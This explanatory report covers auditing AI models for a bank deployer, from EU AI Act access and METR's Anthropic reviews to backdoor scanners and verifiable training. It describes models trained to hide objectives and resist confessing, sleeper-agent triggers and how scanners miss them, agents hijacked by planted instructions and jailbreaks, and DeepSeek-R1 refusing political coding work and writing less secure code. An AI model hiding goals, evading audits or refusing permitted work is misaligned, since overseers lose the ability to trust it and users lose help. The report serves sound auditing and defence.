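Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to follow by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

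### What each kind of access adds

The proposed assurance levels are based on the assumption that auditors find more when they have deeper access to a model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested this assumption in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by giving a language model a hidden objective and asking four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers so that the language model learns to produce higher-scoring ones. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents describing errors in such reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from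 reward models. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

All three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. Between them, they searched the data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only query the model through an API and did not find the objective.

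This is encouraging for white-box auditing, but four teams are a tiny sample. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure does not show which mattered more. The data may have mattered a great deal, since it contained documents describing the errors the model was exploiting.

In *AuditBench*, a larger follow-up, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) separated some of these factors. They built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making up to ten guesses per investigation. A judge model decided whether any guess was right.

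| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that gets the model to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a white-box method that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

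The three best tools were all black-box. They needed the helper model to write the openings, because an agent that wrote them itself did no better than with ordinary chat. White-box tools helped with some of the easier models, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made almost no difference with models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations.

The agent's success also depended on the type of behaviour. In 64 investigations using ordinary chat, it found a concern for animal welfare 60 times but excessive deference to users only 17 times. With a set of longer automated conversations, it found the deference more often (41 times) but the concern for animal welfare less often (37 times).

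AuditBench weakens the case for white-box access, but it doesn't refute Marks and colleagues. None of the agent's tools searched the training data, which all three successful teams had. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent could fail to recognise good evidence that a tool had found, or fail to draw the right conclusion from it. A stronger agent or a human expert might do better. The three best tools also need control over the raw text that the model continues. A chat API may not allow that, and a customer without it would be closer to the 35.5%.

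The hardest models to audit had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Even the best tools lost most of their advantage on these models. At least with current tools, an audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence about a model whose developer has trained it well to hide something.

### What a customer receives

Few customers can commission an audit, so most rely on documents. Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities, safety tests and known problems. System cards help customers choose what to test, but the developer decides which results to include.

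Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to give documentation to companies that build those models into their own AI systems. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters (roughly, the number of weights) and input limits, as well as the type and origin of its training data and how the developer prepared it. The developer may still protect trade secrets. A bank that builds its own assistant on a model would generally be entitled to this documentation, but one that buys a finished assistant would probably have to ask the seller.

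The second document that the act requires is a public summary of the training data. In the European Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most scraped text. A bank could learn from the summary that the developer used a certain public collection, but it could not search the data for its customers' names. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

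A contract can add audit rights. Another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires banks' contracts for services that support critical or important functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit. It is debatable whether an assistant that answers customers' questions supports such a function. Even where these rights apply, they are much better suited to checking data centres, security controls and the handling of customer data than to finding out what a model learned in training.

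### What the EU AI Office may demand

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can obtain much more information. It can require the developer's full technical documentation, including the model's design, the training process, the computing power used and the energy consumed. For models that the act treats as posing systemic risk (in practice the most capable ones), the documentation must also describe the developer's evaluations and adversarial tests.

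The office may evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

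The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments to the act kept that date but delayed most of the duties for high-risk AI systems. These duties now start in December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The bank therefore has more time to prepare its loan-scoring model, but the developer of its assistant already has to comply.

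A customer cannot use the AI Office's powers, nor can it expect to read the documents the office collects, because the office must protect trade secrets. But a company that builds on a general-purpose model can complain to the office that the developer has broken the AI Act. If the developer refuses to hand over the required documentation, a complaint may work better than relying on the company's own lawyers.

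### What METR saw at Anthropic, and what the public got

METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has reviewed Anthropic's claims about catastrophic risk several times, with growing access. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. For its review of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received answers to more than two dozen questions and saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version.

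In one of these reviews, METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about research automation. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. The reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

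They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had less faith in the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so anyone who read only that version would have got too favourable a picture.

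The November assessment went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

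METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's internal capability index, the speed-up was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models in the analysis. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration, which it also called substantially uncertain.

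METR freely stated its overall conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. So METR was quite unsure even with access, and outsiders could not check whether they would have interpreted the evidence the same way.

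A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows how much the wording of a public report can matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of two". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

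METR's access between August and October resembled AAL-2 in its length and in including interviews and internal records, but it covered a much narrower question than a full audit would. None of these reviews amounts to approval of the bank's assistant. METR was studying catastrophic risks and the pace of research, and a model can do well in both areas and still wrongly promise a customer a loan.

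### Secrecy and secure access

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and each auditor who holds a copy gives thieves another place to steal it from. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen. Internal documents can also help competitors. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

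The usual reply to the security argument is that auditors can work at the developer's offices or on monitored company devices, sign confidentiality agreements, and divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything. Mergers use a similar arrangement, in which a small "clean team" of the buyer's advisers studies documents that others on the buyer's side may not see. Anthropic has adopted part of this approach. In October it announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work, according to a Japanese news report by Akinai (2026).

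When tests run on the developer's equipment, the developer may also be able to watch them and prepare for the next round. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments that protect both sides. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one, built with software from the nonprofit OpenMined on Nvidia chips that isolate a computation from the rest of the machine. So far the approach has worked only for small systems that were not in commercial use.

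Secure access does little to resolve the problem of trade secrets, because the auditor still cannot take away most of what it saw. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra argues that if other scientists cannot check an evaluator's reasoning, its verdict is worth much less and nobody can tell whether the evaluator was rigorous or lenient. Cotra also thinks that developers need to see each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, and that this happens mainly through publication.

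Anthropic's argument is strongest for the November assessment, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help a competitor do the same. It would be a much weaker reason to hide how often a model leaks personal data or ignores an operator's instructions, because a rival could do little with those figures. Not every outside review has needed heavy redaction. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR their most capable internal models in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it marks, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

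Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the public gets a summary while the company's board, and in some cases regulators, get the full report. They also want each audit to list the conditions under which its findings hold and to lapse when those conditions change. That list may be more useful to the bank than the audit's overall conclusion, because the bank would know which findings no longer apply to its assistant if the developer has replaced the model or changed its filters since the audit.

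## Inspecting an open-weight model

A bank that downloads a model for its assistant can run every check that a customer of a closed model can, and several more, without the developer's help. A sensible inspection starts with the file and the code that comes with it, because weeks of testing would be wasted if the file turned out to be a forgery. It then moves on to the model's behaviour and internals, and leaves any changes to the weights until last.

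### The file and its code

Zingg and colleagues describe an attacker who alters the weights of a popular model and offers the altered version under the same name on a website that looks genuine. To rule this out, the bank computes a hash of each downloaded file (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes) and compares it with the hash the developer published.

If the two hashes differ, the bank does not have the developer's file, though the cause could be a broken download or a newer version rather than an attack. If they match, the bank has the right file, as long as the published hash is genuine. A forger who copies the developer's page can put a hash on it that matches a fake file. To guard against this, the developer can digitally sign the hash with a private key. The bank then checks the signature with the developer's public key, which it should get from somewhere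 other than the download page. A valid signature is strong evidence that the file came from the developer, but it is not evidence that the model is good.

Many organisations run a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an 8-bit version of the Chinese model rather than the 16-bit original, because Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version itself. A quantised file has a different hash from the original. If the bank quantises a model itself, it should start from a file it has checked and record the new hash.

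Models also come with small programs that load the weights or the data. Zingg and colleagues cite research that found malicious loading scripts in some models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. Opening weights saved in some older file formats can also run code, whereas the newer safetensors format holds only numbers and labels. People can read code, so malware scanners and an experienced programmer are useful for checking it. The bank should still open everything first on an isolated machine that holds no customer data. Malware in a script is reason enough to reject the download, but the bank can't learn anything about the weights from finding that the scripts are clean.

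### Tests on the bank's own machines

The bank could copy much of CAISI's procedure. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers with the settings recommended by the developer, Z.ai. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to check its setup. It did not use Z.ai's API, and warned that API tests might give different results, especially on security.

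Reproducing a published score shows little more than that the files perform as claimed on that benchmark. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its V4 Pro model appeared about level with American models released two months earlier. On a set that CAISI had fixed in advance and kept partly private, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

A deployer that runs the weights offline also writes the whole prompt, so nobody else can slip in an instruction to conceal knowledge. Concealment by prompt can be hard to detect. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, trained or prompted models to feign ignorance of a topic, such as athletes or wars. They then trained a classifier to detect the concealment from short stories that the models wrote on other subjects. It was about 98% accurate for trained concealment, which had made the models' prose more repetitive,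 but only 63% accurate for prompted concealment. For prompted models with 70 billion parameters or more, it did no better than chance. Concealment that comes from training would still be present in the downloaded weights.

Security tests have produced very different results for different Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI reported results for R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time. Agents built on it, meaning programs that let the model use tools such as email, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their data. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

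GLM-5.2 did much better in 2026. CAISI hid attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, using the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and task. None of these hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system tailored attacks to the model, it needed more attempts to succeed than with other open-weight models, but fewer than with closed American ones. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious questions about hacking, but never refused in ten tasks that required writing working exploits. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not refuse such work either when CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested it.

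CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, and it published the DeepSeek results with a statement from Commerce Secretary Lutnick that "American AI dominates". But its favourable findings on GLM-5.2 suggest that it was not just looking for faults, and anyone with the weights can rerun the public parts of its tests. A bank should still test the particular model it plans to use, because a model's Chinese origin is evidently a poor guide to how easily an assistant can be hijacked.

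### Political censorship

Behavioural testing works well for detecting political slant because testers can guess most of the sensitive topics in advance. CAISI asks a model questions and measures how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agree with. In the 2025 evaluation, answers from DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as those from the American models. Later that year, CAISI found that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points when the test was in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A bank that tested the model only in English would therefore learn little about the answers its Chinese-speaking customers would get.

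A model's overall refusal rate can hide which topics it refuses. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models with Wikipedia articles between July and September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time. But the topics DeepSeek refused included freedom of speech in China, the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule.

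To separate censorship from general caution, a tester needs a comparison. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) sets one up with four Chinese and four American models and 58 pairs of harmful requests, one political and one not, matched for severity. The quantity of interest is

(P − N for Chinese models) − (P − N for American models)

where P is the refusal rate on political requests and N the rate on the others. If Chinese models simply refused more of everything, the two differences would be about equal and the result would be close to zero. The small number of models limits what the test can show. There are 70 ways to label four of eight models "Chinese", so even the most extreme result would come up by chance once in 70 times.

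Refusals seem to be rare in ordinary business use. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports 18 persistent refusals in 23,736 attempts (0.08%) by eight models from Chinese providers, and none by other models. But the refusals followed a pattern, with all three DeepSeek models refusing the same five questions about the distiller Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. The results also depended on how the request reached the model, because a provider can filter requests outside the weights. A bank that runs the weights itself avoids the provider's filter but still gets any refusals the model learned in training.

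### Political wording and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a subtler effect in programming tasks that had nothing to do with politics. The American security company ran the raw weights of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, so that no filter in DeepSeek's app or API could affect the results. It wrote 50 tasks and combined each with 121 variations of the system instructions. The variations described the customer in ways irrelevant to the task, for instance as a financial institution based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike ran each prompt five times, making 30,250 requests per model. A judge model rated the security of the code. On 85 answers that a person also rated, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

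R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when its instructions contained no politically sensitive wording, and 27.2% of the time when they mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, although it is closer to 43%. References to Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. In a separate experiment, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community group without any real login checks, leaving its administration page open to everyone. CrowdStrike repeated the experiment several times and found severe flaws each time, whereas a website for a football fan club had milder ones.

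The design is good, but the Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Each variation had 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. With 121 variations, a few large differences would appear by luck. CrowdStrike says that several differences were statistically significant but does not explain how it allowed for the number of comparisons. However, luck is a less convincing explanation because the affected wordings were mostly ones sensitive in China.

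R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, which American and European models almost never did. It often planned the code in detail in its written reasoning, then declined to help in its final answer. CrowdStrike ran the model without an outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

None of this shows intent to sabotage code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause, and thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, which accidentally made its code worse. The political refusals are easier to explain as deliberate policy, but behavioural tests cannot prove that they are.

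The effect may also spread to other models. A smaller version of R1, made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, often showed more extreme biases than R1 itself. Knowing who trained the original weights is therefore not enough to rule out such biases. DeepSeek has since released newer models, and a bank would have to repeat the experiment on them, preferably with its own system instructions and the place names its customers use.

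### Linear probes

With the weights in hand, the bank can also study what happens inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes one of these lists, *h*, and estimates the probability *p* that some property is present:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

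Here *w* contains one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but a toy example with two could have *h* = (2, −1), *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1. The weighted sum plus *b* is then 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probe gives a probability of σ(1.5), or about 82%.

Suppose the bank wants to know whether its assistant distinguishes complaints from ordinary questions. The bank labels 2,000 customer messages, runs them through the model and saves the activations from one layer. It then fits *w* and *b* on half of the messages, choosing the values that make the correct labels most probable, and tests the probe on the other half.

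If the probe does well, that layer contains information about complaints, or about something that often accompanies them, such as angry punctuation. The model may still not use this information when it decides whether to pass a message to a person. If the probe fails, the information may be missing, in another layer, or in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect.

Probes have worked well on sleeper agents, models that researchers deliberately give a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that they almost always gave a higher score to a case where the model was about to misbehave than to an ordinary one. The probes' training examples did not include the trigger. Such a probe can alert the bank when the trigger arrives, but it does not identify the trigger. It may also fail on another family of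 models, or on a backdoor that an attacker trained to evade it.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the bank has to decide in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders can reveal properties that nobody thought of labelling. They are useful because a single number in an activation usually plays a part in many unrelated things, which makes it almost impossible to interpret. An autoencoder rewrites the activation as a much longer list of features, *f*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from that list:

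f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Researchers train W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ on a very large number of activations to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sum of the features in f)

The left-hand term is the error in rebuilding the activation. The other term penalises the use of many features at once, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active. To interpret a feature, researchers read the texts on which it is most active. If those texts all concern overdue payments, for example, they label the feature "overdue payments".

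A feature's label is an interpretation, and an active feature does not always affect the output. *LLM Forensics* (2026), by researchers at the French institute Inria, studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The models' features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some features that detected the trigger did not control the switch. The researchers had to remove or activate features to find the ones that did. Removing certain features suppressed the switch, and activating others caused it without the trigger.

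An inspector who finds a suspicious feature should do the same before concluding that it causes anything. Not finding one is weaker evidence, because the autoencoder may not have learned the relevant feature and never reconstructs the activation exactly.

### Scanning for backdoors

Unlike the Inria researchers, a bank would not know the trigger. Several groups have built scanners for this situation. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced one for open-weight models. It samples text from the suspect model without a prompt, because the model may have memorised parts of the poisoned examples, and uses that text to reconstruct the trigger.

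Other scanners examine how fine-tuning has changed the weights. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes a method that subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the fine-tuned version. A script finds the main directions of the change, scores every token in the vocabulary by how closely it aligns with them, and produces a one-page list of the tokens that the fine-tuning affected most. A language model reads this list together with a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do, and reports any other change that could affect security. In the main experiment, the backdoor made generated code send its web requests to the wrong address.

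*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) and *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also report tests of scanners that examine weights. The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis*.

| Scanner | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, for backdoors with a fixed output | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
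| Bulut, for full fine-tunes of a very small model | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | All in that run | 2 of 6, or 0 of 6 after a correction |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 4 of 5 | All 17 marked "suspicious" |

Most of these samples are too small to establish the false-alarm rate. Zero false alarms out of 13 is still compatible with a true rate of around 20%. The two false alarms out of six came from models trained at a different learning rate, a setting honest developers routinely change. A scanner that marks every clean model "suspicious" gives a bank little help in deciding whether to deploy a model.

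Bulut's 320 clean models give a much better estimate of the false-alarm rate, 2.2%, but even that rate can be too high. Suppose one in 100 fine-tuned models has a backdoor and the bank scanned 10,000 of them. It would catch about 85 of the 100 backdoored models and wrongly flag about 217 of the 9,900 clean ones, so roughly 72% of its alarms would be false. An alarm should therefore lead to further tests rather than an accusation.

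Bulut also reports that the method found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, small add-on matrices that many companies use to fine-tune models cheaply, and none of 12 backdoors that changed a single character of an address. When the same language model compared the outputs of the two models on six example tasks, it caught 46 of the 47 main backdoors and 41 of the 48 in adapters. On this evidence, a bank that receives a fine-tuned model should run the cheap comparison of outputs before trying more elaborate methods.

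Memorisation is not reliable either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. The experiment tested the premise of Microsoft's scanner, not the complete tool. A different problem, shown in *ToxScreen* (2026), is that a search for triggers also turns up general jailbreak strings. In one model, the real trigger ranked 345th among the candidates.

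*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that searching for triggers is pointless if a poisoned model writes insecure code all the time, because there is no trigger to find. The paper also reports that BAIT, an established scanner, missed poisoned code models and flagged clean ones.

Better scanners will help against careless attackers, but Zingg and colleagues note that some backdoors are provably undetectable even with full access to the weights.

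### Changing the weights and testing again

Finding a fault is often easier than fixing it. Suppose the bank discovers that its assistant promises loans to customers who write in Polish. It can fine-tune the model on several hundred corrected replies, and the assistant will then probably pass the original test. But fine-tuning only rewards better answers to the examples in the new data, so the old behaviour may remain in the weights and return when a request is phrased differently or a conversation is long.

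Zingg and colleagues report that neither fine-tuning nor unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour, reliably removes a fault. Sometimes the fault remains but is harder to detect, which can leave the bank worse off because a test that used to catch it no longer does. They conclude that only retraining from scratch can ensure that a fault is gone, but a bank cannot afford this and a developer will not do it for every fault report.

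Zingg and colleagues may be slightly too pessimistic about partial repairs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a method called targeted latent adversarial training, which removed backdoors more successfully than earlier methods when the trigger was unknown. Zingg and colleagues also mention editing methods that can correct an outdated fact in minutes. If the assistant quotes last year's limit on deposit insurance, such an edit may be all the bank needs.

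After any change, the bank has a new model with a new hash. It should repeat all its tests, since a repair in one place can cause damage elsewhere. It should also add questions that nobody used in the repair, and it has to refit its probes because training shifts the activations they rely on.

The developer's fixes may never reach the bank. Ordinary software has app stores and automatic updates, but downloaded weights have no established equivalent. Users who run a model offline may not hear of a new version, and those who have fine-tuned the old one may be unable to apply the patch or may find that it breaks their setup. The bank needs an employee who watches for new releases and has time to repeat the fine-tuning and tests. Switching to another open-weight model that doesn't have the fault is often the most practical remedy.

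The lack of an update channel also has an advantage. The developer cannot withdraw or change the bank's copy, so test results remain valid as long as the bank keeps the same weights, settings and instructions. If researchers describe a new attack next year, the bank can try it on the exact weights it has been using to answer customers and find out whether they were already vulnerable. The provider of a hosted model may have retired that version by then.

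## Checking how a model was trained

Suppose the bank wants a model whose history it can check, so it picks a fully open one and downloads the weights, data and training code. A matching hash shows that the bank has the developer's file, but not that the developer made those weights from that data with that code. The developer could have trained on extra documents and left them out of the release, even if everything it published is genuine.

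Reproducible builds are a good solution to this problem for ordinary software. Anyone can compile the published source code under controlled conditions and compare the result bit by bit with the program the developer distributes. If the two match, the program came from the code. Compiling takes little computing power, so one person working alone can catch a developer who cheats.

Zingg and colleagues write that language models have no equivalent. Very few organisations could afford to train a large model twice, and the second run would almost certainly produce different weights even if everyone had been honest.

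Unlike the assistant, the bank's loan-scoring model is small enough that the bank can retrain it on the same machine with the same software and settings and expect the same file.

### Why a second run gives different weights

Training usually starts from random weights. *SciCheck* (2026), a proposal for verifying training runs, points out that two runs with different starting weights produce different but equally valid models, so there is no single correct result to compare against. A developer can deal with this by publishing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, but rounding is harder to deal with.

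Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation. As a result, the order of an addition can change the answer. In double precision, a format with about 16 significant decimal digits:

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) = 0

In the second sum, the computer has to store −10¹⁶ + 1 first. At that size the format can hold only even numbers, so the computer rounds the result back to −10¹⁶ and the 1 disappears.

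Training involves a great many long sums, mostly in formats with fewer digits than this. A graphics chip (GPU) splits each sum among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) identifies this summing inside specialised hardware as a primary source of the differences, and notes that even one chip can give different results if it schedules the work differently.

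In each training step, the computer runs a batch of text through the model, calculates how to change every weight to improve the predictions (the gradient), and makes the change. A tiny rounding difference in one step alters the starting point of the next, so after thousands of steps, two runs using the same data and settings end up with different weights. A developer who had secretly added extra documents could therefore blame rounding for any mismatch between the original run and a repeat of it.

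### How OPEN-1B makes training repeatable

Gensyn released OPEN-1B in September 2026 to show that a developer can remove this excuse. Gensyn's *Verde*, which explains the company's verification system, describes its network as a market where anyone can offer computing power. The company therefore has a commercial interest in checking strangers' work.

Most training software has a "deterministic mode" that gives the same result every time on the same machine. Donaghy and colleagues wanted the same result, to the last bit, on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. Their library, RepOps, adds numbers in one fixed order on all of them, even when another order would be faster on a particular chip. It also removes smaller differences between chips. For example, Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes every other chip do the same. It calculates each random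 number from the seed and a position, so the result doesn't depend on how many chips share the work.

The data needs a fixed order too. Ordinary data loaders change the batches when the number of GPUs changes. OPEN-1B instead uses a single stream of text, cut into windows of 4,097 tokens, and only the seed and the list of files determine the sequence. The machines also combine their gradients in a fixed pattern of pairs, which is slower than the usual method.

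At every training step, the software computes a hash of the data, the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's state (running averages that help determine the next change to the weights). Anyone can download the materials, replay a step on one computer and compare the hash. The replay program performs the computations of each of the 48 GPUs in turn, adds up their gradients in the original order and updates the weights.

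A step typically took 28 seconds on the cluster. A single GPU from the cluster would need roughly 20 minutes, and a laptop much longer. Replaying the whole run on that one GPU would take more than three years, which is why Donaghy and colleagues want many independent auditors to replay different steps. Gensyn published full checkpoints only every 100 steps, so an auditor who picks a step in between presumably has to start from the checkpoint before it and replay the steps up to that point.

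OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion parameters. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps over 29.5 days. On six machines with eight GPUs each, an optimised version in PyTorch, the standard training software, was 5.2 times as fast, not counting the time spent on hashing. With a hash at every step, as in the actual run, OPEN-1B processed 169,400 tokens a second against PyTorch's 1,136,000, so PyTorch was about 6.7 times as fast. Gensyn expects to recover most of the hashing time by moving that work onto the GPUs.

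To limit the slowdown, Gensyn trained most of the model in 8-bit arithmetic, which made its predictions noticeably worse than those of the same design in 16-bit PyTorch. OPEN-1B also does poorly on benchmarks, averaging 25.4, compared with 31.9 for Ai2's OLMo 2 1B at the same stage. OLMo had been trained on ten times as much text, so repeatable arithmetic is not the only reason for the gap. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, OPEN-1B scores 25.9% and OLMo 26.9%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing and too low for a bank to use either model with customers.

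The audit has some gaps. It covers pretraining but not the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions, which a usable assistant also needs. Donaghy and colleagues do not report how many training steps outsiders have replayed. RepOps is also proprietary, so auditors have to use a closed library from the company that trained the model. If a fault in RepOps affected the training and the replay in the same way, the hashes would still match. An auditor could guard against this by writing an independent version of the same rules, but this would take considerable effort.

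The share of the run that auditors replay matters because a single step can hold a lot of text. A step in the main phase holds about 4.7 million tokens, or some 3,500 documents of average length. If Gensyn had trained on undeclared text in just one step, auditors who together replayed a random tenth of the run would have a 10% chance of finding it.

### Cheaper checks and stronger proofs

Researchers have proposed several other ways to verify training, and most of them avoid the fivefold slowdown by proving less or trusting more.

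In proof-of-learning, the developer saves checkpoints and a record of the data, and a verifier reruns a few short stretches of the training. The verifier accepts a stretch if the new weights are close enough to the saved ones. It has to allow some difference because of rounding, and a careful forger can try to stay within that allowance. Zingg and colleagues consider the method too fragile to rely on.

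Proof-of-training-data relies on the fact that language models briefly do unusually well on text they have just seen. If a checkpoint shows this effect for the declared data, the model probably trained on it. But the effect also appears if the developer added other data as well. In tests on a model with 100 million parameters, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that this kind of check could not reliably detect added data.

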